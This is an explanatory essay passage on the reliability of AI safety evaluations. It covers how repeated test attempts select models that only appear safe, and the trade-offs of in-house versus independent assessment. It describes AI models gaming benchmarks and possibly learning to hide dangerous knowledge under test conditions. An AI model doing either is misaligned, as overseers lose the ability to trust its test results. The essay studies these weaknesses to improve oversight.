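The following figures assume that the model had an even chance of being safe before the test:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a model which passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

After 20 attempts, a pass is almost no evidence that the model is safe. In real training, a pass is usually stronger evidence than this, because many changes do make a model safer. It can also be weaker, since training on examples that resemble the test pushes the model directly towards passing. Cotra notes that developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

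Developers can reduce the problem by using some tests during training and others to decide on release. They can also have people or models search for new kinds of misconduct instead of repeating a fixed list of tests. This works for longer, but a developer who keeps training until the searchers find nothing has still selected a model that those searchers cannot catch.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. If questions from a virology test leak into the training data, the model's score rises, though this error at least favors caution. A score that falls after safety training is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge or may have learned not to reveal it under test conditions.

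An outside evaluator could keep a test secret, run it once near the end and publish the result. But if the model failed, the developer would want to know why, and once it had used the test to fix the fault, the test would no longer be a reliable check. The evaluator would then need a new test, which is expensive in a field like virology, where specialists have to write the questions. Embedded evaluators could also count how often a developer had used each test during training. Published scores rarely include that number, and the table above shows how much it can matter.

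### The case for assessment inside the company

Many of the best arguments for in-house assessment are about developers' knowledge of their own systems. The people who trained a model know which parts of the process went badly, much as an aircraft manufacturer's engineers know more about their design than the regulator does. They can also test a model every week, while it's still easy to change. An outsider who arrives shortly before release may find a serious fault when the company least wants to hear about it.

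Independent audits can also make secrets harder to protect, especially in biology. A proper evaluation may need details of what a model can do with dangerous viruses, and each extra organisation that holds those details increases the risk of a leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation with access to several leading developers will attract more attempts.

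Outside review can also make a company less careful if its staff assume that someone else will find the problems. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Access alone does not make an evaluator competent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

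Still, in-house teams can miss problems for months. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes a gap in a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the company then revised its risk rating for that category. In-house teams may also cut corners under pressure, as when Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 debug the software that was evaluating it.

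A developer could keep most of the advantages of in-house testing by letting outsiders repeat part of it. The developer would run its own safety tests and commit to the results. An evaluator chosen and paid by someone else would then rerun a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would require agreement only on whether the results can be reproduced, not on how safe a system must be. It would probably catch an error like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no", but it would not correct a survey that asked the wrong questions.
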